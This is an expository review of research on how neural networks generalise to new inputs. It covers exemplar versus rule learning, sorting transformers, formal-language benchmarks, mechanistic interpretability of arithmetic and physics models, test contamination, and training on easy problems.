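In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner picks up more easily. People tend to go by shape and would probably say "fep". The zero-shot condition checks that the learner can use colour with a new shape. Partial exposure then adds a blue circle. Only the exemplar learner changes its answer, because the red circle now has as much in common with a "fep" as with a "dax", so the drop in accuracy from zero-shot to partial exposure measures how much a learner relies on resemblance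 to training examples.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried this on points in a plane, with two features that were equally easy to learn. A linear classifier showed no drop in accuracy, a method that explicitly compares new points with old ones showed a large drop, and small neural networks fell in between. They then trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When no training review contained the word "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. In the partial-exposure condition, half the training reviews of one sentiment contained "film" and none of the other sentiment did. Accuracy on test reviews of the other sentiment that contained "film" fell to 30.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A pure exemplar learner with no preference between features would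 have stayed near 50%, but the word was much easier for this network to learn than the sentiment. In the cue-conflict condition, its accuracy was 19.7%.

Image classifiers had a similar weakness at every size tested. One network was trained to tell men from women using photographs of celebrities that included no blond men. It classified 60% of blond men correctly when the training data included blond women, and 75% when it included no blond people. Correlation between hair colour and sex does not fully explain such drops, because other training sets with the same correlation but a different mix of combinations did not produce them.

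These results are from 2022 and concern types of network that transformers have since largely replaced. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) repeated the partial-exposure test on transformers in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. A transformer can be trained on examples, which changes its weights, or given them in its input, which does not. Transformers trained on artificial data relied entirely on the rule when they had been trained on the examples, and entirely on resemblance when the examples were in the input. With examples in the input, a language model with 70 billion parameters relied partly on the rule, while one with 1 billion relied on resemblance.

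So exemplar-based generalisation is not a fixed trait of neural networks. It is less clear why the transformers' weights favoured rules when the LSTM's did not. Chan and colleagues used stimuli in which neither feature was easier to learn, which removes one of the LSTM's handicaps. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small networks trained on points in the plane also had equally easy features and still showed a drop. The language models are also several generations old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

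### Two ways to sort a list

A network's random initial weights can determine which solution it learns, even with the same architecture and training data. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers, drawn for example from 1 to 256. Each network had two attention layers, although one is enough for the task. Each layer had a single attention head, the unit that looks up information elsewhere in the sequence. All the networks compared here sorted 16-number lists perfectly.

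To see how the trained networks sorted lists, Gatmiry and colleagues removed the second attention layer from each one and tested it again. In almost every network, the share of lists sorted correctly either stayed near 100% or fell to about 0%. Removing the first layer instead made every network fail. They call the networks that still worked without the second layer single-stage and the others two-stage. Two-stage networks sorted much longer lists almost perfectly, while single-stage networks failed on them.

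After writing each number, a network must find the next higher one in the list. If a list contains $K$ of the numbers from 1 to $N$, the chance that the next number is exactly 1 higher is $K/N$. With $N=256$, that is 6% for a list of 16 and 50% for a list of 128, so small gaps are much more common in long lists.

Single-stage networks sort badly when the numbers are crowded together. Their one working attention layer spreads its attention over several numbers just above the current one, and later parts of the network pick out the right one. The attention covers about 3.6 numbers at the training length and 8.7 at eight times that length. Crowding can also cause failures on short lists. The networks sort random lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but they cannot reliably sort a scrambled run of 16 consecutive numbers. Such a run turns up about once in $4\times10^{22}$ random lists, and training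 used about 250 million. Longer lists therefore cause failures only indirectly, because crowding that is rare at the training length becomes common.

In two-stage networks, the first layer handles small gaps and the second takes over as gaps widen. Most of these networks could still find a next number that was 1 higher after their second layer was removed. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the second layer to attend to a wrong number, the network almost always wrote that number, whatever the gap. Redirecting the first layer's direct effect on the output worked only for small gaps and had almost no effect by a gap of 20. The first layer may also help the second by supplying an upper limit for its search. When the researchers pointed the first layer at a chosen number, the second layer usually attended to something between the current number and the chosen one.

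The relative scale of the two layers' initial weights also affected how many networks became two-stage. With equal scales, 26 of 100 did. Making the second layer's initial weights 30% larger made all 100 two-stage, and making the first layer's 20% larger produced none, possibly because a layer with larger initial weights receives larger updates and learns first. Once the first layer can solve the whole task, the training loss changes the second layer very little. The difficulty of the task also matters, as a wider range of numbers made two-stage solutions more common and wider networks made them rarer.

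### Whether simpler solutions generalise better

Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions, and simple solutions to generalise better. The sorting result goes against the second expectation, because the solution that used fewer layers did worse on long lists. But when Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find the smallest number in a list, single-stage networks did better than two-stage networks on longer lists. The two-stage networks failed when many numbers lay close to the minimum, which happens more often as lists grow. They did better, however, on some inputs that contained duplicates.

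In both tasks, a solution's success can be predicted from which inputs it gets wrong and whether those inputs become more common in the new domain. This is harder to use as a guide than simplicity, because it requires knowing both where the solution fails and how the inputs will change. Results were more mixed in a third task, paying out a sum by always taking the largest coin that fits, though networks that relied on the second layer tended to generalise better.

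The number of layers is also a crude measure of simplicity. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer a second attention head, every network in one setting was single-stage, and all of them sorted long lists. Networks with only one layer and two heads did too. The failure on long lists is therefore specific to single-stage solutions with a single head. A two-headed layer is arguably less simple than a one-headed one, so simplicity has to be defined before it can be used to predict which networks will generalise.

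Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, defends the link between simplicity and generalisation using two definitions of simplicity. By the first, a network is simpler if its training loss changes less when its weights change slightly; by the second, it is simpler if a smaller network can learn to imitate it more accurately. Glowacki trained transformers with about 1.3 million parameters to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, as coming from gluons or from W bosons. The training loss for one version included a penalty for any change in its output after a Lorentz boost, a transformation of the particles' energies and momenta that should leave the answer nearly the same. That version was simpler by both definitions.

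The two versions were almost equally good at the training task. When Z bosons replaced W bosons, the simpler version put a random pair of jets in the right order 94.3% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the other. With top quarks, the figures were 53% and 42%, and guessing would give 50%. This is weak evidence that simplicity helps, because the gap for Z bosons is within the variation between the three training runs, and a classifier that scores 53% is nearly useless. The penalty also built in a fact about physics, so Glowacki's comparison can't separate the benefit of a simpler function from that of a correct assumption.

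### Comparing architectures

In the largest of these experiments, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) compared architectures on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. It trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them. Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s takes a fixed amount of memory, because the machine only has to track whether the count so far is odd. Reversing a string of any length takes a stack, on which only the top item is accessible. Duplicating a string takes a tape that the machine can read and write at any point.

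Delétang and colleagues trained the networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The scores below are the percentage of output symbols that were correct in the best of ten training runs. A score of 90% or more counted as success.

| Architecture | Parity | Reverse string | Duplicate string | Bucket sort | Tasks solved, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network (RNN) | 100.0 | 62.0 | 50.3 | 27.9 | 4 |
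| LSTM | 100.0 | 60.9 | 57.6 | 99.3 | 5 |
| RNN with a stack | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.8 | 78.1 | 7 |
| RNN with a tape | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 | 11 |
| Transformer | 52.0 | 62.3 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 2 |

Guessing scores 50% on the first three tasks and 20% on bucket sort, in which the network sorts symbols from a small alphabet. Among the recurrent networks, success roughly followed the type of memory. An architecture without the right memory could fit its training strings perfectly and still fail on longer ones, however much data it received. The scores are for the best of ten runs, so they indicate what an architecture can learn, and an ordinary run may do worse.

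Transformers' results fitted the hierarchy badly. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the positional encodings, which mark where each symbol stands in the string, because positions past 40 produce encodings that did not occur in training. The network's internal activity on strings of 150 symbols looked nothing like its activity on strings of 40. Sorting suffers less from this problem because the order of the input does not affect the answer. Gatmiry and colleagues left positional encodings out of their sorting networks.

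Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2025) object in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* that the Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, whereas Delétang and colleagues' networks turned one string into another. They trained RNNs, LSTMs and transformers to give yes-or-no answers for 18 languages, again with training strings of up to 40 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Transformers still did worse than the other two on most languages. On parity, the best of 40 transformers reached only 60% accuracy, even though the researchers used strings of up to 80 symbols to choose when to stop training.

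However, some rankings changed with the form of the task. One language consists of strings whose first and last symbols match. Transformers averaged 99% on it and simple RNNs 60%, while Delétang and colleagues had found RNNs better at the equivalent task. An architecture's score therefore depends partly on how the experimenter poses the task. Butoi and colleagues' transformers, and those in the table above, also had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Current language models can write out such steps, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do.

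### New combinations of familiar parts

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, tested new combinations rather than a wider range of inputs, such as longer strings. They used small pictures modelled on the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each picture is a 32 by 32 pixel grid containing one object, which has one of two shapes and one of two colours. The network must draw the picture as it looks after one of two actions. In one version of the task the actions shift the object in different directions, and in the other they rotate it by 90 or 180 degrees.

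Two shapes, two colours and two actions make eight combinations, and training covered four of them. Of the other four, three differed from some training combination in only one respect, and the last differed from every training combination in at least two. A network that had learned shape, colour and action separately should handle all eight.

The researchers compared a transformer, two older kinds of standard network, and two networks of their own that build the output by copying input pixels. All five did well on new pictures of the training combinations. In the shifting task, the transformer drew about 40% of the pictures correctly when the combination was new in one respect, and the older networks drew at most 10% correctly. None of the three drew any correctly for the remaining combination. One of the custom networks, which tends to copy whole rows and columns, scored 100% on every combination.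 In the rotation task, where copying whole rows and columns is a poor fit, no network generalised fully, including this one. The custom networks solved only some of the pictures that were new in one respect.

When test examples in the shifting task were new in one respect, nearly all the mistakes of the convolutional network (a standard image model) showed the correct object shifted in the wrong direction. The network had apparently learned which action goes with which object. This heuristic was right for some of the training objects but wrong for the new combinations.

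Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also traced which input pixel the custom networks copied to each place in the output. The networks copied pixels in blocks of rows and columns, with no sign that they treated the object as a unit. The paper correctly concludes that near-perfect accuracy on new combinations does not show that a network has learned reusable parts. But moving rows and columns is a correct way to shift a picture, whatever the object's shape or colour, so the networks may well have learned an abstraction for the shifting task. Their failure at rotation shows that a solution can be right for one task but differ from the one a person would use for both.

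### How varied training data changes the solution

Changing the training data can also change which solution a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song et al., 2025) studies a copying task in which a trigger symbol appears twice in a sequence, and the network must follow the second trigger with the same symbol that followed the first. An induction head, a mechanism common in language models, does this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the symbol after it.

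In the training data, $\ell$ irrelevant symbols come before the first trigger, and another $\ell$ separate the answer from the second trigger. This puts the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$ and the answer at $\ell+2$, exactly halfway along. A network can get every training example right by copying the symbol at the halfway point, without locating the first trigger. This shortcut fails when the two stretches of irrelevant symbols have different lengths.

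Kawata and colleagues proved that the solution a one-layer transformer learns depends on the ratio

$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)},$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$. If $R$ is below a certain threshold, the network learns to search for the trigger, and it works on any arrangement. If $R$ is above another threshold, the network fails on some new arrangements. Both thresholds are of the order of 1 divided by the number of different trigger symbols.

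The shortcut requires a separate association for each $\ell$, linking position $2\ell+3$ to position $\ell+2$, and only sequences of the corresponding length strengthen it. Sequences of every length strengthen the general association between a trigger and its earlier appearance. More lengths therefore weaken each positional association relative to the general one, while more triggers divide the general association among them. Short sequences have more influence because attention starts evenly spread, which gives each of their symbols more weight.

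If all sequences have the same length, $R$ is 1. With ten equally common values of $\ell$, $R$ falls to 0.34 if they run from 1 to 10, and to 0.10 if they run from 100 to 109. Variety therefore changes what the network learns, even though the shortcut is right on every training example in all three cases. One could not predict this by counting the rules that fit the data. The proof covers only one large training step for each of two weight matrices, in a network that is given the previous symbol directly, but Kawata and colleagues report a similar switch in experiments with ordinary training.

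Other experiments vary the number of training tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that transformers trained on few tasks behave as if every new sequence came from one of those tasks. With more training tasks, they shift towards a general method that also suits new tasks. This happened for both linear regression and a task about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes transformers trained on sequences from 8 to 1,024 random processes, each defined by a table of probabilities for the next symbol. Throughout training, their predictions closely matched one of four known methods, two that memorise and two that generalise.

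More variety in the training data is not always better. In the example of the blond men, adding photographs of blond women made the classifier worse. Gatmiry and colleagues found a trade-off when they varied the length of the training lists. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 64 numbers could sort a run of consecutive numbers, because lists that long contain many small gaps. But the largest gap that a network could cross shrank as the training lists got longer. With training lists of only four numbers, even two-stage networks did not generalise perfectly.

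### What small experiments leave out

Experiments on small models can give the wrong idea of how size affects generalisation. When Chan and colleagues gave their transformers more layers and attention heads, the models still generalised by resemblance from examples in the input. Among pretrained language models, the larger ones relied more on rules. The researchers could not tell whether their own networks were still too small or whether size helps only in combination with natural language.

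The tasks are also cleaner than most real ones. A list has one correct order, whereas hospitals may label identical X-rays differently, so there may be no exact rule for a network to find. Each network also usually learns a single task, whereas a large model learns many at once and might reuse in one task what it learned in another. An experiment on a single task cannot detect such reuse.

Even in these controlled settings, it is hard to compare architectures fairly. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis had little basis for tuning their networks, because accuracy on familiar combinations did not predict which settings would work on new ones. Delétang and colleagues note that when a network fails in their experiments, suitable weights may exist that training did not find. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether random initial weights also determine which of several possible solutions larger models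 learn from natural data.

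## Inspecting what trained networks compute

Gatmiry and colleagues distinguished two kinds of sorting network by removing a layer, although both kinds perfectly sorted lists like those they were trained on. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, applies the same approach to individual neurons. A researcher who knows which rule a network follows can predict its answers on unlabelled inputs.

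### From a candidate circuit to a test

A circuit is a set of a network's parts that together perform one task. To find a candidate, researchers often look for parts whose activity varies with something relevant, such as the answer to a sum. But a network can contain information it doesn't use, so researchers also change the activity of some part and check whether the output changes as their account of the circuit predicts.

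Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching on language models that complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They first ran another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and stored the activity of every component. They then ran the original prompt again, with one component's activity replaced by its stored value. If the original answer, 158, became less likely, or the other prompt's answer, 38, became more likely, that component mattered to the answer.

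To see how much of the behaviour the important components explained together, they replaced the activity of everything else with its average over many arithmetic prompts. This removes information about the particular sum. They then computed the circuit's faithfulness,

$$F(c)=\frac{S(c)-S(\varnothing)}{S(M)-S(\varnothing)},$$

where $S$ is the model's score for the correct answer, relative to its highest score for any answer. $S(M)$ is for the whole model, $S(c)$ for the circuit alone, and $S(\varnothing)$ for the model with every component averaged. For Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, faithfulness was 0.96 on average. This measures how strongly the circuit supports right answers, which is related to accuracy but isn't the same thing.

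### A learned algorithm for clock arithmetic

The clearest case of a learned algorithm comes from modular addition, in which sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The networks soon got every training pair right but most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump known as grokking.

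The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotation. An ordinary clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1 and each hour is 30°, shows the steps:

1. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90°, which gives (0, 1).
2. It combines them using the identities $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$ and $\sin(a+b)=\sin a\cos b+\cos a\sin b$. The result is (0.866, 0.5), the point at 30°.
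3. It scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the point. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

If all 113 numbers were on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and an answer off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely avoids such near-ties by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart, respectively. If all five circles had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one about −2.

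Interventions supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also edited the neurons' activity, removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

They then looked back through training for the same five frequencies. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. The trigonometric circuit formed over the next 8,000, while the loss on test pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. Tracking these frequencies therefore revealed progress that the test score didn't show. But it depends on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, so it couldn't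 have predicted the jump.

### The pizza solution and later revisions

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. When they fixed the attention weights so that the network could not easily multiply, it still learned the task. They concluded that it represents the two numbers as points on a circle and averages the points instead of adding their angles.

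On the clock face, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1, which is at 30°. The midpoint of 6 and 7, which also sum to 1, lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines are shaped like pizza slices.

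This method should fail when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have a different sum from 2 and 8, but the midpoint of each pair is the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one of the network's circles. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as expected. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

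In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released, treating all the neurons of each frequency as a group. They found that the first layer of neurons in the supposed clock network had the same disc-shaped arrangement as in the pizza network. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the clock version does not arise naturally in practice. This revises the account of how the network combines points on circles, but not the finding that it uses circles.

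An unsuitable tool can also hide an algorithm, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. Networks trained on modular multiplication, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, seemed to use every frequency, with no simple method behind them. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transform suited to multiplication reveals a few clean frequencies. The network uses a kind of logarithm to turn multiplication into addition.

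Even in this simple task, most networks may do something else. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer networks, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models released by 2024. One of them, Llama 3 8B, receives each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, not digit by digit. The correct answer becomes readable only in the second half of the network, so the researchers examined the neurons there.

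One neuron is highly active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it then raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of the correct answer, 158, but it raises the scores of 157 and 159 about as much. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. The neurons' effects on the scores add up, and no single neuron determines the answer. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers below 165. Only 158 then gets a higher score from all three.

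About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness, or 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each of the four operations. An automated procedure matched 91% of these neurons to at least one pattern that a person would recognise. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

Removing all the neurons of one heuristic type lowered accuracy on sums that fit the heuristic by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. The remaining accuracy is consistent with the account that several heuristics support each answer. The researchers then chose which neurons to remove for each sum separately. In Pythia, a model with published intermediate versions, removing the 25 most relevant heuristic neurons from each layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons lowered it much less. This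 held in every version they tested, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

Sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than sums it got right, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of heuristics. However, the neurons matching the sums it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons also failed to respond to sums that fit their pattern.

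Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they defined the heuristic types themselves, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units of the answer, and argues that this is structured computation beyond heuristics. The two descriptions may partly overlap, because a neuron that favours results ending in 8 is a heuristic in the first and could be part of the units circuit in the second.

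### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Comparing quantities is a simpler task, and its exact rule is easy to state. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven language models questions such as which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m. The right answer depends on the sign of

$$(\log r_1-\log r_2)+(\log s_1-\log s_2),$$

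where $r$ is the number and $s$ the size of the unit. In this example the two brackets are 1.96 and −2 in base-10 logarithms. The total is −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly larger.

All seven models were accurate when one quantity was much larger and became less accurate as the two got closer. A model that converted units with small errors would also fail on close pairs, so this pattern alone does not point to heuristics. Sasaki and colleagues therefore tested which features best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. These are the shares of variation explained for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on metric lengths. Near-ties are pairs in which the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

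| Features used to predict the preference | All pairs | Near-ties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the quantities | 69% | 2% |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 69% | 4% |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |

If two lengths in different units are nearly equal, the larger number must go with the smaller unit, so the two cues, number size and unit size, conflict. In such cases the model's preference depended mostly on these cues and hardly at all on which length was greater. A model that converted units with small random errors would not produce this pattern.

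The researchers also took the parts of the model's activity that best matched the number difference and the unit difference, and replaced them with activity from other prompts. These swaps steered the answer more reliably than swaps of the converted quantities. But the researchers tested a prediction made by adding the two exact differences, which always gives the right answer for the swapped values. The swaps are therefore evidence that the model handles numbers and units separately, but only the regression shows that it does so approximately.

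Sasaki and colleagues caution that one model may use both heuristics and exact computation, and that their methods don't rule out the latter. Swapping the converted quantities also worked better than chance. When they gave such questions to a version of Qwen3 that writes out its reasoning, it often converted the units explicitly, though on easy pairs it sometimes only wrote that one quantity was clearly larger.

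### From orbits to forces

Another kind of test examines how a network learns something new, without inspecting its internals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position on unseen simulated systems. Those systems came from the same distribution as the training systems, so the score cannot show whether the model had learned Newton's laws or some other way of continuing orbits.

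To find out, they trained the model further on the gravitational forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. They then trained it on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of systems, and one of these formulas was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When a simple model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the right law every time.

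Their inductive-bias probe makes this a general test. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. The tester proposes a state, the facts that should determine every answer, and makes many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state. The tester then trains a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and compares the copies' predictions on new inputs. If the model relies on the proposed state, inputs with similar states should get similar predictions.

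For the orbits, the state consisted of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

The board game Othello, where the state is the arrangement of pieces, allows a simpler version. Let $\hat m_D$ be the copy trained on dataset $D$. The probe estimates

$$\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\text{same board}\big]\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\text{different boards}\big],$$

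and rescales both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62. One with no training on games scored 0.71 and 0.84, so the games had given it no advantage. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same legal moves, and legal moves are all that the training task requires.

The probe shows what a network carries over to a new task, whereas reading a circuit shows how it does its present one. Readouts can recover several descriptions of the state without showing which one the model uses, and the probe avoids this weakness. But it can test only a state that someone has proposed, and a model might use a rule in its original task without applying it to a new one. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models with better probe scores learned new tasks about the board more easily, so the probe measures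 something of practical use.

The results were nearly as bad when Vafa and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, even in a version that gave the model two labelled points from every orbit. These tests address the objection that the original orbits contain too little information. A planet is so much lighter than its star that its mass barely affects its path, so a model cannot infer the mass from the orbit, and the force depends on it. In the test on our own solar system, they had also scaled the forces so that the masses cancelled out.

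In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blame the way the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. A network needs accurate distances to compute an inverse-square law, but the best linear readout of the trained model's representation of these bins explained only 86% of the variation in position.

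Vafa and colleagues had found that continuous coordinates worked worse. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that build up from step to step, and fixed it by adding noise to the inputs during training. What the network then learned depended on how many past positions it received. A readout recovered the force almost perfectly when the network received two positions. When it received 100, the readout recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well.

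This objection weakens any general claim that transformers cannot learn such laws. It also suggests that networks can learn something other than Newton's law or a jumble of heuristics, because an ellipse exactly describes one planet's path around one star. The ellipse-fitting networks made better long-range predictions than the force-based ones because they were less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based networks to do better on truly unfamiliar cases, but this is speculation. Their evidence also relies on readouts, which don't show that a network uses the force it represents.

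### When heuristics amount to a rule

If a set of heuristics gives the right answer on every possible input, it computes the same function as the rule, so testing its answers cannot distinguish the two. The distinction between heuristics and a rule is even less clear in modular addition, where a single pizza circle is unreliable and the network becomes accurate by adding up the scores from several, much as a language model adds up the effects of many neurons.

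Each circle contributes to every sum according to the same formula, so a few circles cover all sums. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 640, which needs other neurons. A bag of heuristics therefore works only where training has supplied heuristics, and it can have gaps even within the range covered by the training data.

Three kinds of input could reveal whether a model uses heuristics or the exact rule. Near-ties between quantities in different units give the heuristics conflicting cues, while the exact rule still applies. Larger numbers would test whether the heuristics stop working beyond some range, although Llama 3 encodes a number above 1,000 as several symbols, so the change in encoding might cause a failure there. New tasks that depend on the same facts, like the force test, can show that a model has learned only enough for its original task. If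 a model passes all of these tests, the distinction matters much less to its users, even if its neurons look like a bag of heuristics.

### What inspection can add to validation

Inspection is most useful for deciding what to test. Researchers can use the proposed circuit to choose test pairs that are opposite on a given circle. A random sample of sums would contain few such pairs, and someone who knew only the model's average accuracy would have no reason to look for them. Similarly, if inspection showed that a pneumonia model relies on signs of a portable X-ray machine, a hospital would know to test the model on X-rays of healthy patients taken with one.

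Certifying that a large model will be right in a new domain is much harder. A faithfulness of 0.96 is an average over prompts the researchers chose, all of which the model had answered correctly. What the circuit leaves unexplained may matter more on other prompts. Some of Li and colleagues' bracket networks followed a first-bracket heuristic only on unfamiliar strings, so a circuit that fully explained their answers to familiar strings could have omitted the heuristic.

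Interventions can also fail without revealing why. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied addition in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Readouts recovered the carry (the 1 that passes to the next column) from the model's internal activity. Dalton then tried to switch the carry in 64 pairs of sums chosen so that exactly one digit of the answer should change. The best method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time, and direct patching never did. The experiment cannot show whether the model does not use carries, whether it spreads them over many components, or whether the interventions targeted the wrong place.

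Models that write out their reasoning are also harder to inspect, because part of the computation takes place in the text. When Dalton gave earlier versions of Olmo 3 written reasoning from the final version, they answered more accurately than with reasoning from the earlier versions. An account of the neurons alone would miss what the text contributes. Dalton knows of no study that has established that a reasoning model runs a conventional algorithm internally, even for addition.

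Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain how a one-layer network performs one task, and the task's 12,769 possible inputs are few enough to check directly. Nobody can check every input to a large model in a new domain, so measuring its accuracy there still requires labelled examples from that domain or some substitute for them.

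## Language models on harder and altered problems

Researchers rarely know exactly what a large language model was trained on, so they can't easily tell which inputs are new to it. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and the text supplies the labels. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with answers. An experimenter can control the fine-tuning data, but most developers do not disclose the pretraining data. A test question that seems to come from a new domain may have appeared in the pretraining data, along with its answer.

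### Signs that a model has seen the test

Contamination is the presence of test questions in the training data, and researchers usually have to infer it from a model's answers. *ReverseMath* (2026) reports that when maths problems were rewritten to ask for a different quantity, models sometimes still gave the answer to the original problem. One model correctly worked out −1, rejected it because a number of feet cannot be negative, and gave the original answer, 20. Such errors were rarer on newer test sets, which models are less likely to have trained on. This is consistent with contamination, although the newer sets also contain different kinds of problem.

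*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested recall more directly by showing nine language models the first 40% of existing riddles. Some models completed many of the riddles almost word for word, up to 43% of the set. Models that recalled more riddles also tended to solve more (rank correlation 0.88), though stronger models might simply be better at both.

### Training on easy problems

Comparing versions of one model that differ only in their fine-tuning data avoids part of this difficulty, because they share the same pretraining. Several groups have done this with easy and hard problems, because people can label easy problems cheaply and reliably but make many mistakes on hard ones.

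Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used school and college science questions, trivia and grade-school maths. They rated difficulty by six human measures, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, and by one measure of how easily smaller models learned the answers. Their main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, either received eight or ten examples in its prompt or trained on 160. They scored the result by

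$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{A_{\text{easy}}-A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{hard}}-A_{\text{none}}},$$

where each $A$ is accuracy on hard test questions after easy examples, hard examples or none. If accuracy were 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gap.

In most experiments, training on easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. The share fell when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions was very large. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. Easy data could be the better choice when hard data had more labelling errors. In one test, easy data was better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

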